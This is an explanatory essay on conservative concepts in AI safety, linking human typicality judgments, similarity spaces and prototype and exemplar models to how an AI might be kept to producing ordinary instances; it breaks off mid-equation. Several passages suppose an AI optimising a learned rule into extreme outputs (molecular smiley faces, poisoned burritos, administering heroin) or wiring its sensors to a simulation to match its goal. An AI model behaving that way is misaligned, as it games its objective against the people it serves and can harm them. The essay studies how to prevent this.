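# Human typicality judgments and non-metric similarity as targets for conservative concepts

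## Ordinary instances as a limit on what an AI may produce

In AI safety research, a conservative concept is a deliberately narrow learned category. It covers the examples people have labelled as instances and as little else as possible, while staying simple enough to describe. An AI that has to produce an instance of such a category, such as a screwdriver or a meal, should then produce an ordinary one.

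Psychologists measure typicality, which is how good an example of a category people judge an instance to be. Most people, for example, judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Typicality is close to what "ordinary" means, so human typicality judgments are a natural candidate for the standard a conservative concept needs. A machine's ability to apply that standard depends partly on whether distances in some fixed space can reproduce the judgments, and psychologists have long had evidence that human similarity does not always behave like distance.

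### From sorting things to making them

The problem appears when a system starts making things instead of sorting them. A classifier that tells screwdrivers from other objects may do well on every object people hand it. But if the same system builds whatever its rule rates most highly, or the easiest thing to make that the rule accepts, it will search among objects that nobody collected for its training, and the best-scoring one may be very odd. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why this happens. If an objective depends on only $k$ of the $n$ variables that a system controls, the system will often push the other variables to extreme values, and people may care a good deal about one of those variables.

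Their example is a system that sees 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. Its users would like "a pretty average screwdriver", but an extremely tiny one may be cheaper and easier to make, and may satisfy the learned rule just as well. Extra negative examples are of limited help because the strange objects that a search turns up are often missing from the training set, people have trouble labelling them, and the neural networks of 2016 still had other bad cases after training on many corrected ones. Distance from the classifier's boundary doesn't separate the ordinary from the strange either. *The Role of Typicality in Object Classification* (2016) says that images near the boundary between two categories may be atypical, but that atypical images also turn up far from it.

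The worry began with older systems but persists today. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* discusses a current version, in which training leaves an AI with a tangle of inhuman drives that earn high ratings during training but lead to catastrophe on unfamiliar inputs. Its author thinks the concern has real force but finds it less worrying than Yudkowsky does.

### A boundary both simple and narrow

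The fullest statement of the proposal is *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on Arbital, an online reference site that covered AI alignment. It opens with an example in which someone has a category of numbers in mind and, when asked, says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it while 4, 14 and 28 do not. Many rules fit those seven answers, including these four.

| Rule | What it accepts | Simple? | Conservative? |
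|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many numbers, including −1 and $9^{999}$ | Yes | No |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | Nine numbers | Yes | Yes |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | Seven numbers | Slightly less | More so |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | Four numbers | No | As far as possible |

A natural reaction is that this is ordinary machine learning with a heavy penalty for false positives, that is, for accepting things that do not belong. A commenter on the Arbital article wrote that idea down roughly as

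$$L = (1-\lambda)\,(100\,FP + FN) + \lambda R,$$

where $FP$ and $FN$ are the rates of false positives and false negatives, $R$ is a penalty for complexity and $\lambda$ sets how much that penalty counts. Try it on the table. All four rules classify all seven numbers correctly, so $FP$ and $FN$ are zero in every row and the factor of 100 multiplies nothing. Only $R$ is left to choose between the rules, and it favours "all odd numbers". The penalty can act only on mistakes that the data reveal, whereas the danger lies in cases on which the data are silent.

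A conservative learner therefore needs a cost for the sheer amount that a rule accepts. Among the rules $C$ that fit the answers, it might pick the one that minimises

$$\text{complexity}(C) + \beta \cdot \text{size}(C).$$

When $\beta$ is zero, the choice is the simplest rule. As $\beta$ grows, the choice moves down the table towards the bare list. Neither extreme is useful. Taylor and colleagues point out that a system with a perfectly minimal concept of a screwdriver would accept only the 10,000 objects it had seen, could not copy any of them to the precision of its scans, and so would report that it cannot make a screwdriver.

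How much a rule accepts is also harder to measure for screwdrivers than for numbers, because nobody can count the possible screwdrivers. Any estimate requires some notion of similarity to determine which differences between objects matter. Accepting screwdrivers with scratched handles should hardly enlarge the category, while accepting ones with a shaft one millimetre long should enlarge it a lot.

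### Smiling faces and burritos

A very early idea for giving an AI good goals was to train it on smiling faces as examples of what to bring about. Arbital generously assumes that the AI learns about faces in the world, not just its own camera images. Even then, the simplest concept that separates smiling faces from everything else in the training data might include microscopic smiley shapes made of a few molecules. An AI that maximises smiles would make these shapes, because the same amount of matter can form far more of them than people. A narrower concept might include only smiles on the faces of actual humans who feel pleasure.

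In the burrito example, an AI sees five burritos and five other things, and then has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. None of the five negative examples contained botulinum toxin, so the simplest rule that fits the examples doesn't exclude it. The trainers could add a burrito poisoned with botulinum as a negative example, but the AI might then use ricin, and if trained to avoid ricin too, it might use radioactive iodine-131. The hope behind conservatism is that the trainers won't have to think of every poison. The five positive examples all happened to be free of poison, so a rule that stays close to them should exclude poison too, while still allowing a sixth burrito that differs from them at the molecular level.

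For that hope to hold, the boundary has to enclose burritos themselves, not just pictures of them, because a poisoned burrito and a wholesome one can look identical in a picture. The AI's description of a burrito also has to give chemical composition enough weight that a trace of toxin puts the candidate outside the boundary. A rule based only on shape, filling and temperature can be very narrow and still accept a burrito that contains ricin.

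The proposal applies to plans as well as products. A conservative planner would make a burrito by buying ingredients and cooking them. It would avoid building nanomachines to assemble one, or would at least flag that step for a person to check. This approach treats unfamiliar cases with caution, whereas Stuart Armstrong's concept extrapolation, the subject of AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), aims to extend a concept sensibly to new cases, such as a sausage-and-bread combination nobody has seen before. Christiano (2016) doubted that conservative concepts need separate work, since a learner that judged burritos well enough would find the safe cases by itself.

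### Typicality as a candidate for "ordinary"

Many rules lie between the simplest one and the bare list, and the proposal does not single one out. Taylor and colleagues wanted concepts that match people's intuitions about conservatism, but they acknowledged that they were not sure such concepts form a natural kind. They summarize the research problem in terms of excluding "highly atypical examples and edge cases", which is close to psychologists' vocabulary. But the related work Taylor and colleagues discuss under that heading is all from machine learning: adversarial examples, inverse reinforcement learning, generative models and anomaly detection.

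Psychologists have a way to measure the missing intuition. Rosch and Mervis, who studied typicality in the 1970s, report that people can reliably rate how well a member of a category fits "their idea or image" of what the category's name means, and that these ratings predict performance in other tasks. Yudkowsky knew of this research years before the 2016 paper. His 2008 essay *Typicality and Asymmetrical Similarity*, on the site Read the Sequences, describes how people are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is one.

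No published work appears to have proposed or tested human typicality ratings as the target for a conservative concept. Kaj_Sotala (2015), in *Concept Safety*, took up the related aim of giving AI systems concept spaces similar to human ones. *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (2024) compares human typicality ratings with those of many models, but to measure what the models have learned, not to limit what they may produce.

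Using typicality as that limit means keeping it apart from three other things that "ordinary" can suggest: membership, frequency and safety.

Membership is whether a thing belongs to a category. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, writes $M$ for the degree of membership, which runs from 0 to 1, and $T$ for typicality. A robin and a penguin are both clearly birds, so $M = 1$ for each, but $T$ is higher for the robin. A limit on $T$ could therefore exclude things that everyone agrees are members. Membership is less certain near the edge of a category. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, had thirty students judge 540 pairs of items and categories in two separate sessions. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed with one another about items such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between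 sessions.

Typicality varies even where membership is exact. Every whole number is either odd or even, but Lupyan (2013), in *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms*, found that a sizeable minority of people think 400 is more even than 798, and that some people classify 798 as odd. Heubner, Cipora and colleagues (2018), in *A Mental Odd-Even Continuum Account*, cite earlier findings that people are slower to judge the parity of 1 and 9 than of 3, 5 and 7, and they suggest that being prime makes a number seem more odd. The four positive cases in Arbital's example, 3, 5, 13 and 19, are all prime, so a learner guided by human typicality might favour primes even if the person meant all odd numbers.

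Frequency is how often a thing occurs or how familiar it is. In *Category Exemplar Production Norms for Hong Kong Cantonese*, participants rated the dog 6.30 out of 7 for familiarity but hardly ever named it as a farm animal. They rated a solar eclipse only 4.25 but named it more often than any other astronomical phenomenon. In *Middle School Students' and Mathematicians' Judgments of Mathematical Typicality* (Walkington, Cooper and colleagues, 2018), mathematicians distinguished objects that are common in everyday life from objects that represent their class well, but middle school students largely did not. An equilateral triangle is familiar, but it has so many special properties that a fact about it may not hold for other triangles.

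The difference between typicality and frequency matters in practice for machines because a generative model has its own measure of how well something fits its training data. That measure may not match what people find natural. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) compares people's ratings of images with the losses of 25 generative models, where a loss is roughly how badly an image fits what the model has learned. The loss on a single image correlated weakly with the ratings, with median correlations from −.20 to .24. Subtracting the loss on the original image from the loss on an altered version worked much better, with median correlations of .747 on one task and .334 on the other. The models therefore hold information about naturalness, but extracting it requires comparing two versions of the same scene. A system that makes a burrito from scratch cannot use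 this method because it has no original image for comparison.

Typicality also differs from safety. *Generating event descriptions under syntactic and semantic constraints* (2024) defined a typical situation for its raters as one in which people and their actions follow "our normal expectations". By that standard a chef who cooks a meal is typical, a waitress who cooks a salad is less typical, though harmless, and an alien who cooks a pencil is hardly typical at all. Conversely, Arbital concedes that a conservative planner with the goal of producing smiles might administer heroin, since heroin is an existing drug and an established cause of pleasure. In some categories typicality rises with harm. Hampton notes that the more aggressive and hateful people become, the more typical they are as bullies. At best, typicality can stand in for safety where the ordinary members of a category are safe,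 as ordinary burritos are.

### Similarity, psychological space and the metric axioms

Most accounts of typicality build on similarity, meaning how alike people judge things to be. In a psychological space, each thing is a point, and researchers place the points so that the distances between them predict these judgments. For example, robin is close to sparrow, and both are far from penguin. The distance is a metric if it obeys three axioms for all points $a$, $b$ and $c$.

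- Identity: $d(a,b) \ge 0$, and $d(a,b) = 0$ only when $a = b$. A house is no distance from itself and some distance from every other house.
- Symmetry: $d(a,b) = d(b,a)$. Kansas is as far from Alaska as Alaska is from Kansas.
- The triangle inequality: $d(a,c) \le d(a,b) + d(b,c)$. A stop in Chicago cannot make the flight from New York to Los Angeles shorter than the direct route.

Plenty of familiar quantities fail one of these. Driving time in a town with one-way streets is not symmetric, for instance.

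Researchers usually define similarity as a decreasing function of distance, $s(a,b) = f(d(a,b))$, often with $f(d) = e^{-d}$. Because $d$ is symmetric, $s$ is symmetric for any choice of $f$. Human ratings seem to violate this symmetry, since people rate Mexico as more similar to the United States than the United States is to Mexico.

Elsewhere in their paper, Taylor and colleagues use a metric when they consider how to give an AI the goal of putting a sandwich in a room. A person puts one there, and the AI records that state of the world as $G$. A function $\phi$ reduces any state $S$ to a short list of numbers, and the AI prefers states for which the distance $\|\phi(S) - \phi(G)\|$ is small. They worry that the AI could plug its sensors into a simulation whose state looks close to $G$. But the state just before the AI plugs itself in should look far from $G$, so by the triangle inequality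 it must also be far from any simulated state that is close to $G$. A $\phi$ that forbids such sudden jumps might therefore keep the simulation away from the goal. This argument is valid for distances in $\phi$, but it would apply to human judgments of similarity only if they also obeyed the triangle inequality.

### Pairs of things, and one thing against a category

Whether a metric can reproduce the human sense of the ordinary involves two questions. The first is whether distances in a space can predict how similar people will judge any two things to be. The metric axioms apply directly here, and a single reliable asymmetry in people's similarity judgments is enough to show that distance alone is not enough. The second is whether distances can predict how typical of its category people will judge a new candidate, such as a burrito, to be. Each candidate gets one number, and nobody asks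 how similar the category is to the burrito, so violations of the axioms that are plain in pairwise judgments may matter much less.

A metric can fit any set of typicality ratings for a single category. Suppose we draw the ideal bird as a point on a sheet of paper and put each real bird on a ring around it, closer in for a higher rating. The distances on the paper obey all three metric axioms and reproduce every rating, but they predict nothing, because we used the ratings to place the birds. A metric account of typicality is testable only if the same space, fixed in advance, has to work for both birds and burritos and place candidates that nobody has rated yet.

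## How psychologists measure typicality

Testing whether a space predicts typicality requires typicality ratings. In the early 1970s, Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, collected them by giving raters the name of a category with a list of items under it and asking them to write a number from 1 to 7 beside each item. A 1 means the item is a very good example of their idea of the category, a 4 means it fits moderately well, and a 7 means it fits very poorly. An item's typicality is its average rating across all raters.

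### The rating task

Rosch's first ratings, from 1973, covered only six items in each of eight categories. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, Rosch (1975) collected norms (tables of average ratings) for ten categories with 50 to 60 items each. She started with common English nouns and kept a category if at least five of its members were common and pictures could show its members unambiguously. Seventeen categories were common enough, but she dropped seven for other reasons. For example, she dropped "animal" because people often use it to mean "mammal". The remaining ten were fruit, birds, vehicles, vegetables, sports, tools, toys, furniture, weapons and clothing.

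Asking how good an example something is can sound odd, so the instructions start with colour. Raters imagine a true red, then an orangish red and a purple red, which they might still call red although neither is as good an example. The instructions then describe a retriever as a very "doggy dog" and a Pekinese as a less doggy one. They also tell raters that liking is irrelevant, since a person may prefer to own a Pekinese without thinking that it best represents what people mean by a dog.

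The averages were very stable. When Rosch split her 209 student raters randomly into two halves, the two halves' averages correlated at .97 or higher in every category. Students from the west and east coasts of the United States also agreed closely, with correlations of at least .92. In nine of the ten categories, 95% of the raters gave the top item a 1.

Uyeda and Mandler (1980), in *Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories*, repeated the exercise with 840 items in all and 50 raters for each category. They also suggested that raters imagine teaching a child what a dog is and deciding which dogs to point out. Across the ten categories that both studies covered, the mean correlation between their average ratings and Rosch's was .89. The correlation was weakest for birds, at .71. Some of their ratings follow.

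| Category | Good examples | Poor examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | orange 1.14, apple 1.18 | avocado 5.28, tomato 5.28 |
| Furniture | chair 1.24, table 1.26 | radio 5.30, picture 5.32 |
| Carpenter's tools | saw 1.28, hammer 1.52 | crowbar 5.32, plumb 5.50 |
| Weapons | gun 1.40, pistol 1.40 | hammer 5.86, automobile 6.18 |
| Birds | dove 2.04, bluejay 2.14 | pheasant 4.62, vulture 4.74 |

The hammer appears twice, as a good tool and a poor weapon, because each rating measures how well an item fits a particular category. Ratings also don't compare well across categories. A rule that accepted everything rated better than 2 would accept five fruits and no birds. Averages can also be stable even when individuals disagree. Tomatoes averaged 3.28 as a vegetable, with a standard deviation of 2.30, so many raters must have chosen numbers near opposite ends of the scale.

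Rosch told raters to give a 7, the lowest typicality rating, both to items that fit the category very poorly and to items that aren't members at all, so a 7 doesn't distinguish between the two. The choice of items is a more serious limit for anyone using the norms to restrain an AI. Most came from lists students made when asked to name fruits, tools and so on, and Rosch left out the joke answers. The norms therefore rank familiar kinds of things and don't include ratings for unusual examples, such as a screwdriver with a shaft one millimetre long.

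### Shared attributes

People rate oranges as more typical fruits than olives, but the ratings don't show why. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, proposed that the most typical members of a category are those that share the most attributes with its other members. They took the idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that the things a word refers to need not all share a feature and may instead resemble one another as relatives do. If letters stand for features, four such things might be AB, BC, CD and DE. Each shares a feature with at least one other, but no feature belongs to all four.

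Their main experiment used 20 items from each of six categories, chosen to span the full range of Rosch's norms. Each of 400 students received six items, one per category, and had a minute and a half to list the attributes of each, so 20 students described each item. For a bicycle, they might write that it has two wheels and pedals and that you ride on it. Two judges then deleted attributes that were plainly false. If an attribute listed for one item was plainly true of another, they added it to the other item's list.

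The weight of an attribute is the number of items in the category that have it, from 1 to 20. An item's family resemblance score is the sum of the weights of its attributes,

$$F(i) = \sum_{a \in A_i} n_a,$$

where $A_i$ is the set of attributes of item $i$ and $n_a$ is the number of items that have attribute $a$.

Rosch and Mervis also invented categories of letter strings that are small enough to score by hand. One category has six strings, and the attributes are the letters. M occurs in five of the strings, so its weight is 5, and J occurs in one, so its weight is 1.

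| String | Weights of its letters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| JXPHM | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 | 15 |
| XPHMQ | 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 | 19 |
| PHMQB | 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 4 | 21 |
| HMQBL | 4 + 5 + 5 + 4 + 3 | 21 |
| MQBLF | 5 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 | 19 |
| QBLFS | 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 | 15 |

No letter occurs in all six strings, yet the category has a clear middle. We can also get the same scores by adding up the number of letters a string shares with each member of the category, including itself. JXPHM shares 5 letters with itself and 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 with the others, which again makes 15. So if similarity is the number of shared attributes, a string's family resemblance score is the sum of its similarities to every member of the category, including itself.

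Rosch and Mervis ranked the 20 items in each real category by score and by rated typicality, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the orders were identical.

| Category | Most typical items | Least typical items | Rank correlation | Attributes common to the five most typical | Attributes common to the five least typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | gun, knife, sword | words, foot, screwdriver | .94 | 9 | 0 |
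| Vehicles | car, truck, bus | skates, wheelbarrow, elevator | .92 | 36 | 2 |
| Clothing | pants, shirt, dress | purse, wristwatch, necklace | .91 | 21 | 0 |
| Furniture | chair, sofa, table | closet, vase, telephone | .88 | 13 | 2 |
| Fruit | orange, apple, banana | coconut, tomato, olive | .85 | 16 | 0 |
| Vegetables | peas, carrots, string beans | mushroom, pumpkin, rice | .84 | 3 | 0 |

Typical items had about as many attributes as less typical ones, but more of the other items shared them. The result also didn't depend on the exact weights. The correlations still ran from .84 to .93 when Rosch and Mervis replaced each weight with its logarithm, which makes the step from one item to two count for much more than the step from 18 to 19.

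Four of the six categories had only one attribute that was true of all 20 members, and the other two had none. For fruit, that attribute was "you eat it", which is also true of many things besides fruit. Yet people told the experimenters they felt sure that the members of a category must have many things in common. Rosch and Mervis suggest that these people were thinking of the best examples, which do have many attributes in common.

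An AI that makes a chair has to make a particular chair, and a rating of the word "chair" can't be used to distinguish good examples from poor ones. Rosch and Mervis also ran a version of the study with pictures, using 15 each of cars, trucks, airplanes, chairs, tables and lamps. Thirty-two people rated the pictures for typicality and another 150 listed attributes. The rank correlations between typicality and shared attributes ranged from .69 for lamps to .94 for cars, so the relationship also holds for individual objects, though it is weaker for some categories.

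With three colleagues at Stanford, they also compared the family resemblance scores with positions in a psychological space. For five of the categories, 15 people rated how similar every pair of items was, and a computer program placed the items in three dimensions to fit those ratings. Items with higher family resemblance scores lay nearer the centre, with rank correlations from .89 for furniture to .95 for weapons. This is a success for geometry because the program used only the similarity ratings, without the typicality ratings or attribute lists, but it is limited because each category had its own space.

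The family resemblance score is only as reliable as the attribute lists used to compute it. Rosch (1978), in *Principles of Categorization*, came to doubt that attributes exist in the world independently of the people who list them. For example, people list "large" for a piano, but a piano is large only compared with other furniture. Schuster (2022), in *Prototype frames*, objects that the notion of an attribute applying to an item is unclear and possibly biased. People who have ninety seconds to write a list also tend to write what comes to mind easily, and hardly anyone would include the fact that a burrito contains no ricin.

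### Learning, speed and listing

Typicality also makes a difference in tasks where people aren't asked to judge it. In the letter-string experiment, Rosch and Mervis had thirty students learn to sort strings into two categories by pressing one of two keys. The students heard after each answer whether it was right, and continued until they had twice sorted all twelve strings without a mistake. They then practised for 15 more trials and ranked the strings by typicality. Ten students learned categories built like the one above, but with the letters of each string scrambled.

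| | Score of 21 | Score of 19 | Score of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors while learning | 2.8 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Response time after practice (milliseconds) | 560 | 617 | 692 |
| Typicality (higher is more typical) | 5.0 | 3.4 | 2.1 |

Another ten students learned categories in which every string had the same score, and the strings did not differ reliably on any of the three measures. Because the experimenters controlled the overlap, the differences found when scores varied are good evidence that overlap affects typicality. With categories like fruit and furniture, researchers can only observe that the two go together.

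Typicality also depends on neighbouring categories. In a follow-up, Rosch and Mervis took the strings that all had the same score and taught them alongside a new category that used some of the same letters. Although the original strings were unchanged, those that shared the fewest letters with the new category now averaged 5.3 for typicality, and those that shared the most averaged 1.8. The pictures showed the same pattern. Chairs that had more attributes in common with sofas, stools and cushions tended to be less typical, with a rank correlation of −.67. For cars, compared with trucks, buses and motorcycles, the correlation was −.86. A learner that sees only positive examples would miss this part of typicality.

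With real words, Rosch's 1973 ratings predicted how quickly people confirmed that an item belongs to its category. The difference in speed between good and poor examples was far larger for ten-year-olds than for adults, which Rosch took as a sign that children learn the good examples first. Typicality ratings also predict which words can replace the category name in a sentence. For example, "sparrows" can replace "birds" in a sentence about twenty birds twittering on a telephone wire, but "turkeys" makes the sentence ridiculous.

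People also tend to name typical items when asked to list the members of a category, but this link is weaker. Uyeda and Mandler compared their typicality ratings with an earlier count of how many students had named each item. The rank correlation averaged .55, ranging from .87 for countries to .06 for toys. The correlation between typicality and how often a word occurs in print averaged only .20. Exposure doesn't fully explain the link either, since in experiments with artificial categories people listed the typical members first even when they had seen every member equally often.

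### Typicality and membership

Some pieces of furniture are better examples of furniture than others. Whether this means that the category fades out gradually instead of having a boundary depends on how typicality relates to membership, so researchers have to measure both.

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg had 24 people rate the typicality of the items whose membership the thirty students had judged. The students disagreed and changed their minds mainly on items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets, which have no clear line between members and nonmembers. They based this on the yes-or-no answers, not the typicality ratings. Students could disagree with each other even if each drew a sharp line, since they might draw it in different places, but it is harder to believe that a student has a sharp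 and settled line when that student answers differently the second time.

In *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) found that people rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, much as Lupyan later found with even numbers. People therefore give graded ratings even when a category has an exact boundary, so graded ratings for furniture are no evidence that furniture lacks one. The result doesn't show that furniture has a boundary, though, and the students' changes of mind about bookends still need explaining.

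Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, uses grandmothers as an example. A woman is a grandmother if she is the mother of a parent, while white hair, a rocking chair and home-baked cookies make her a typical one. Hampton concedes that prototype theory does not cover categories defined in this way, but argues that most everyday categories have no such definition and that similarity may determine both typicality and membership in them.

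To test this, he reanalysed McCloskey and Glucksberg's data for 482 items in 17 categories. If similarity underlies both judgments, the share of people who say yes should rise steadily with typicality. He fitted the curve

$$P = \Phi(-2.91 + 0.57\,T),$$

where $P$ is the share of yes answers, $T$ is typicality on a ten-point scale on which high numbers mean typical (with an adjustment for each category), and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. By this formula, about 12% of people accept an item with a typicality of 3, 48% accept one at 5, 86% at 7 and 99% at 9. The curve is almost flat at the top, which is how two things can both be full members and still differ in typicality. Its predictions correlated with the actual shares at .93, and still at .85 when Hampton kept only the 324 borderline items.

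Thirty-six items lay well off the curve. Whales, porpoises and seals got fewer yes answers as fish than their typicality predicted, and tomatoes and olives got more as fruit. Hampton's explanation is that people give more weight to appearance when they rate typicality, and more to a thing's underlying nature when they decide membership. Unfamiliarity also lowers an item's typicality without making people reject it, as with the sea anemone as an animal. If Hampton is right about appearance, typicality alone is a poor safeguard against things that only look right, and an AI's output would have to pass a separate test of membership.

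Judgments of typicality can also differ from judgments of membership. Hampton describes experiments by Rips and Collins (1993), who showed people graphs of populations with two peaks, such as the heights of a group of schoolchildren and their fathers. People judged someone of average height to be more typical of the group than someone at either peak, but less likely to belong to it. An AI that built whatever scored highest on typicality would therefore produce someone taller than nearly all the children and shorter than nearly all the fathers.

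### Ratings and theories of the mind

Rosch wrote in 1978 that to speak of a prototype at all is "simply a convenient grammatical fiction", because these experiments measure people's judgments of how typical things are. She was objecting to how readers often interpreted the research, as showing that the mind stores a prototype of each category and compares new things with it. A category has a literal prototype only in certain laboratory tasks where the experimenter has defined one, for example by drawing a pattern of dots and distorting it to make the other members.

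People could arrive at the same judgments in several ways. They might count how often each attribute occurs in a category, or compare new things with particular instances they remember. Someone might also teach them the good examples directly, by pointing to a garment and calling it a real coat. The findings exclude some theories, such as any that predicts people will verify good and poor examples equally fast. Rosch also thought a bare list of necessary and sufficient attributes probably could not account for everything psychologists had found. But many theories remain, and two that fit the existing ratings equally well may predict different ratings for a candidate nobody has rated.

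## How prototype and exemplar models calculate typicality

People might judge typicality by comparing a new thing with an average of the category, as in a prototype model, or with particular instances they remember, as in an exemplar model. Both kinds of model start from points in a psychological space and can score any point in it, including one that nobody has rated. *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks* (2019) treats both as calculating the similarity of a thing to a description of the category, which is the average of the members in a prototype model and the members themselves in an exemplar model.

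A category with four instances is enough to show how the calculations work. Suppose shoes differ only in how much of the foot and leg they cover, so that each shoe is a point on a line. Two sandals lie at 1 and 2, and two boots at 8 and 9. The average of the four is 5, where there is no shoe.

### From distance to similarity

The usual formula for the distance between two things $i$ and $j$ in a space with $M$ dimensions is the weighted Minkowski distance,

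$$d_{ij} = \left(\sum_{k=1}^{M} w_k\,|x_{ik}-x_{jk}|^{r}\right)^{1/r},$$

where $x_{ik}$ is the position of $i$ on dimension $k$. The attention weight $w_k$ sets how much a difference on that dimension counts. Modellers usually make the weights add up to 1, so that more attention to one dimension leaves less for the others. The shoes have one dimension with a weight of 1, and the distance between two of them is just the gap on the line.

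The exponent $r$ determines how differences on several dimensions combine. When $r = 1$, the differences add up, as they do for someone walking through a grid of streets, and the result is the city-block distance. When $r = 2$, the result is the Euclidean distance, which is the length of a straight line. If two shoes differ by 3 in coverage and by 4 in weight, and both attention weights are 1, their city-block distance is 7 and their Euclidean distance is 5. Nosofsky's *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* follows the common practice of using city-block distance for dimensions that people can easily consider one at a time, such as size and shape, and Euclidean distance for dimensions that people tend to perceive together, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour.

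If the weight on a burrito's chemical composition is zero, the distance between a poisoned burrito and an otherwise identical safe one is also zero, so the model must give both the same typicality.

The next step converts distance into similarity:

$$s_{ij} = e^{-c\,d_{ij}}.$$

Identical things have a similarity of 1, and the sensitivity $c$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With $c = 1$, things one unit apart have a similarity of 0.37 and things three units apart have a similarity of 0.05. With $c = 0.1$, those similarities are 0.90 and 0.74. Multiplying $c$ by ten has the same effect as multiplying every distance by ten.

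The exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who proposed in 1987 that the tendency to generalize from one thing to another falls off exponentially with the distance between them in psychological space. Shepard called this a universal law and found the pattern in data on shapes, speech sounds, Morse code signals and colours. The colour data came from pigeons as well as people.

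Shepard also had an argument for why it should hold, which Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, summarize. Someone learns that one thing has an important property, such as being edible. They assume that it belongs to a region of things with that property, but they don't know how large the region is or where its edges lie. On a line, a region of length $\ell$ that contains the known thing also contains another thing at distance $d$ with probability $1 - d/\ell$, or zero if $\ell$ is less than $d$. Averaging over the possible lengths gives a curve that is steep at first and then flattens. For one natural choice of probabilities for the lengths, the curve is exactly exponential:

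$$\int_d^\infty \left(1-\frac{d}{\ell}\right)\frac{\ell\,e^{-\ell/\mu}}{\mu^2}\,d\ell \;=\; e^{-d/\mu}.$$

Here $c$ is $1/\mu$, so high sensitivity means expecting small regions. The argument concerns a learner who has seen one example. Shepard and Kannappan expect that, with more examples, the curve will move towards the true probability of the property at each point. Exemplar models therefore make an assumption that does not follow from the law when they add up exponential similarities to many instances.

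For decades the evidence for the universal law of generalization came from small sets of simple stimuli. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) tested the law with 605,019 judgments of images of animals, fruits and vegetables. Some people rated how similar two images were. Others judged, for example, how likely the second animal was to have an enzyme that the first one had. A program then placed the images in a four-dimensional space. For the similarity of animals, an exponential curve explained 85% of the variation and a straight line 78%. The gap was wider for fruits, at 58% against 44%. But a quadratic curve came within about a percentage point of the exponential in every category, so these data are better evidence for a curve that flattens out than for an exactly exponential one.

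Marjieh and colleagues fitted their curves to symmetric similarities, so the curves also can't show whether similarity is symmetric. For the enzyme question, they first merged the judgments in both directions between each pair of images, which removed any asymmetry from the data.

Some results don't fit the exponential well. In a reply to a critic, Nosofsky (1988) describes experiments in which similarity followed a Gaussian curve, $e^{-(cd)^2}$, which is nearly flat close to zero and then drops. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025) studied how far people extended descriptions they had worked out for some abstract tangram figures to new ones, and found that a quadratic curve fitted best. The choice of curve can reverse the order in which an exemplar model ranks two candidates.

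### Two scores for one candidate

In a prototype model, the typicality of a candidate $i$ in category $A$ is its similarity to the average $P_A$ of the category's instances:

$$T_{\text{prototype}}(i) = e^{-c\,d(i,P_A)}.$$

In an exemplar model it is the candidate's summed similarity to the stored instances:

$$T_{\text{exemplar}}(i) = \sum_{j \in A} e^{-c\,d_{ij}}.$$

*Modeling Typicality* (Voorspoels, Vanpaemel and Storms, 2008) uses these two formulas for everyday categories such as birds and tools. The sum is the typicality score in Nosofsky's generalized context model, the best-known exemplar model.

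Take a new shoe at 5, halfway between the sandals and the boots. It is at the prototype, so its prototype score is 1, the highest possible. Its distances from the four instances are 4, 3, 3 and 4, so its summed similarity when $c = 1$ is

$$e^{-4}+e^{-3}+e^{-3}+e^{-4} \approx 0.14.$$

A shoe at 2 has distances of 1, 0, 6 and 7, which give a summed similarity of about 1.37. The exemplar model scores the shoe at 5 about ten times lower than the shoe at 2, while the prototype model scores it twenty times higher. The table shows the scores for the lower half of the line, and the upper half is its mirror image.

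| Candidate | Prototype score, $c=1$ | Summed similarity, $c=1$ | Summed similarity, $c=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.37 | 2.85 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.37 | 2.95 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 2.88 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 2.84 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 2.82 |

Much of the tenfold difference arises because the category already contains a shoe at 2, and a perfect match adds 1 to the sum. A shoe at 3 has no perfect match, but it still scores nearly four times as high as the shoe at 5.

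With $c = 0.1$ the difference between the shoes at 2 and 5 almost disappears. When $c$ is small, each similarity is close to $1 - c\,d$, so the sum depends almost entirely on the total distance to the instances, which is 14 for both shoes. Lowering $c$ further will never make 5 the better example, though, because on a line the sum of exponential curves always dips between neighbouring instances, and 5 is the lowest point of the dip between 2 and 8.

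A Gaussian curve behaves differently. With $c = 0.1$ it gives 3.53 at 5 and 3.30 at 2, so the exemplar model now agrees with the prototype model that the shoe in the middle is more typical. The reason lies in an identity that holds for Euclidean distance and $n$ instances:

$$\sum_{j \in A} d_{ij}^2 = n\,d(i,P_A)^2 + \sum_{j \in A} d(j,P_A)^2.$$

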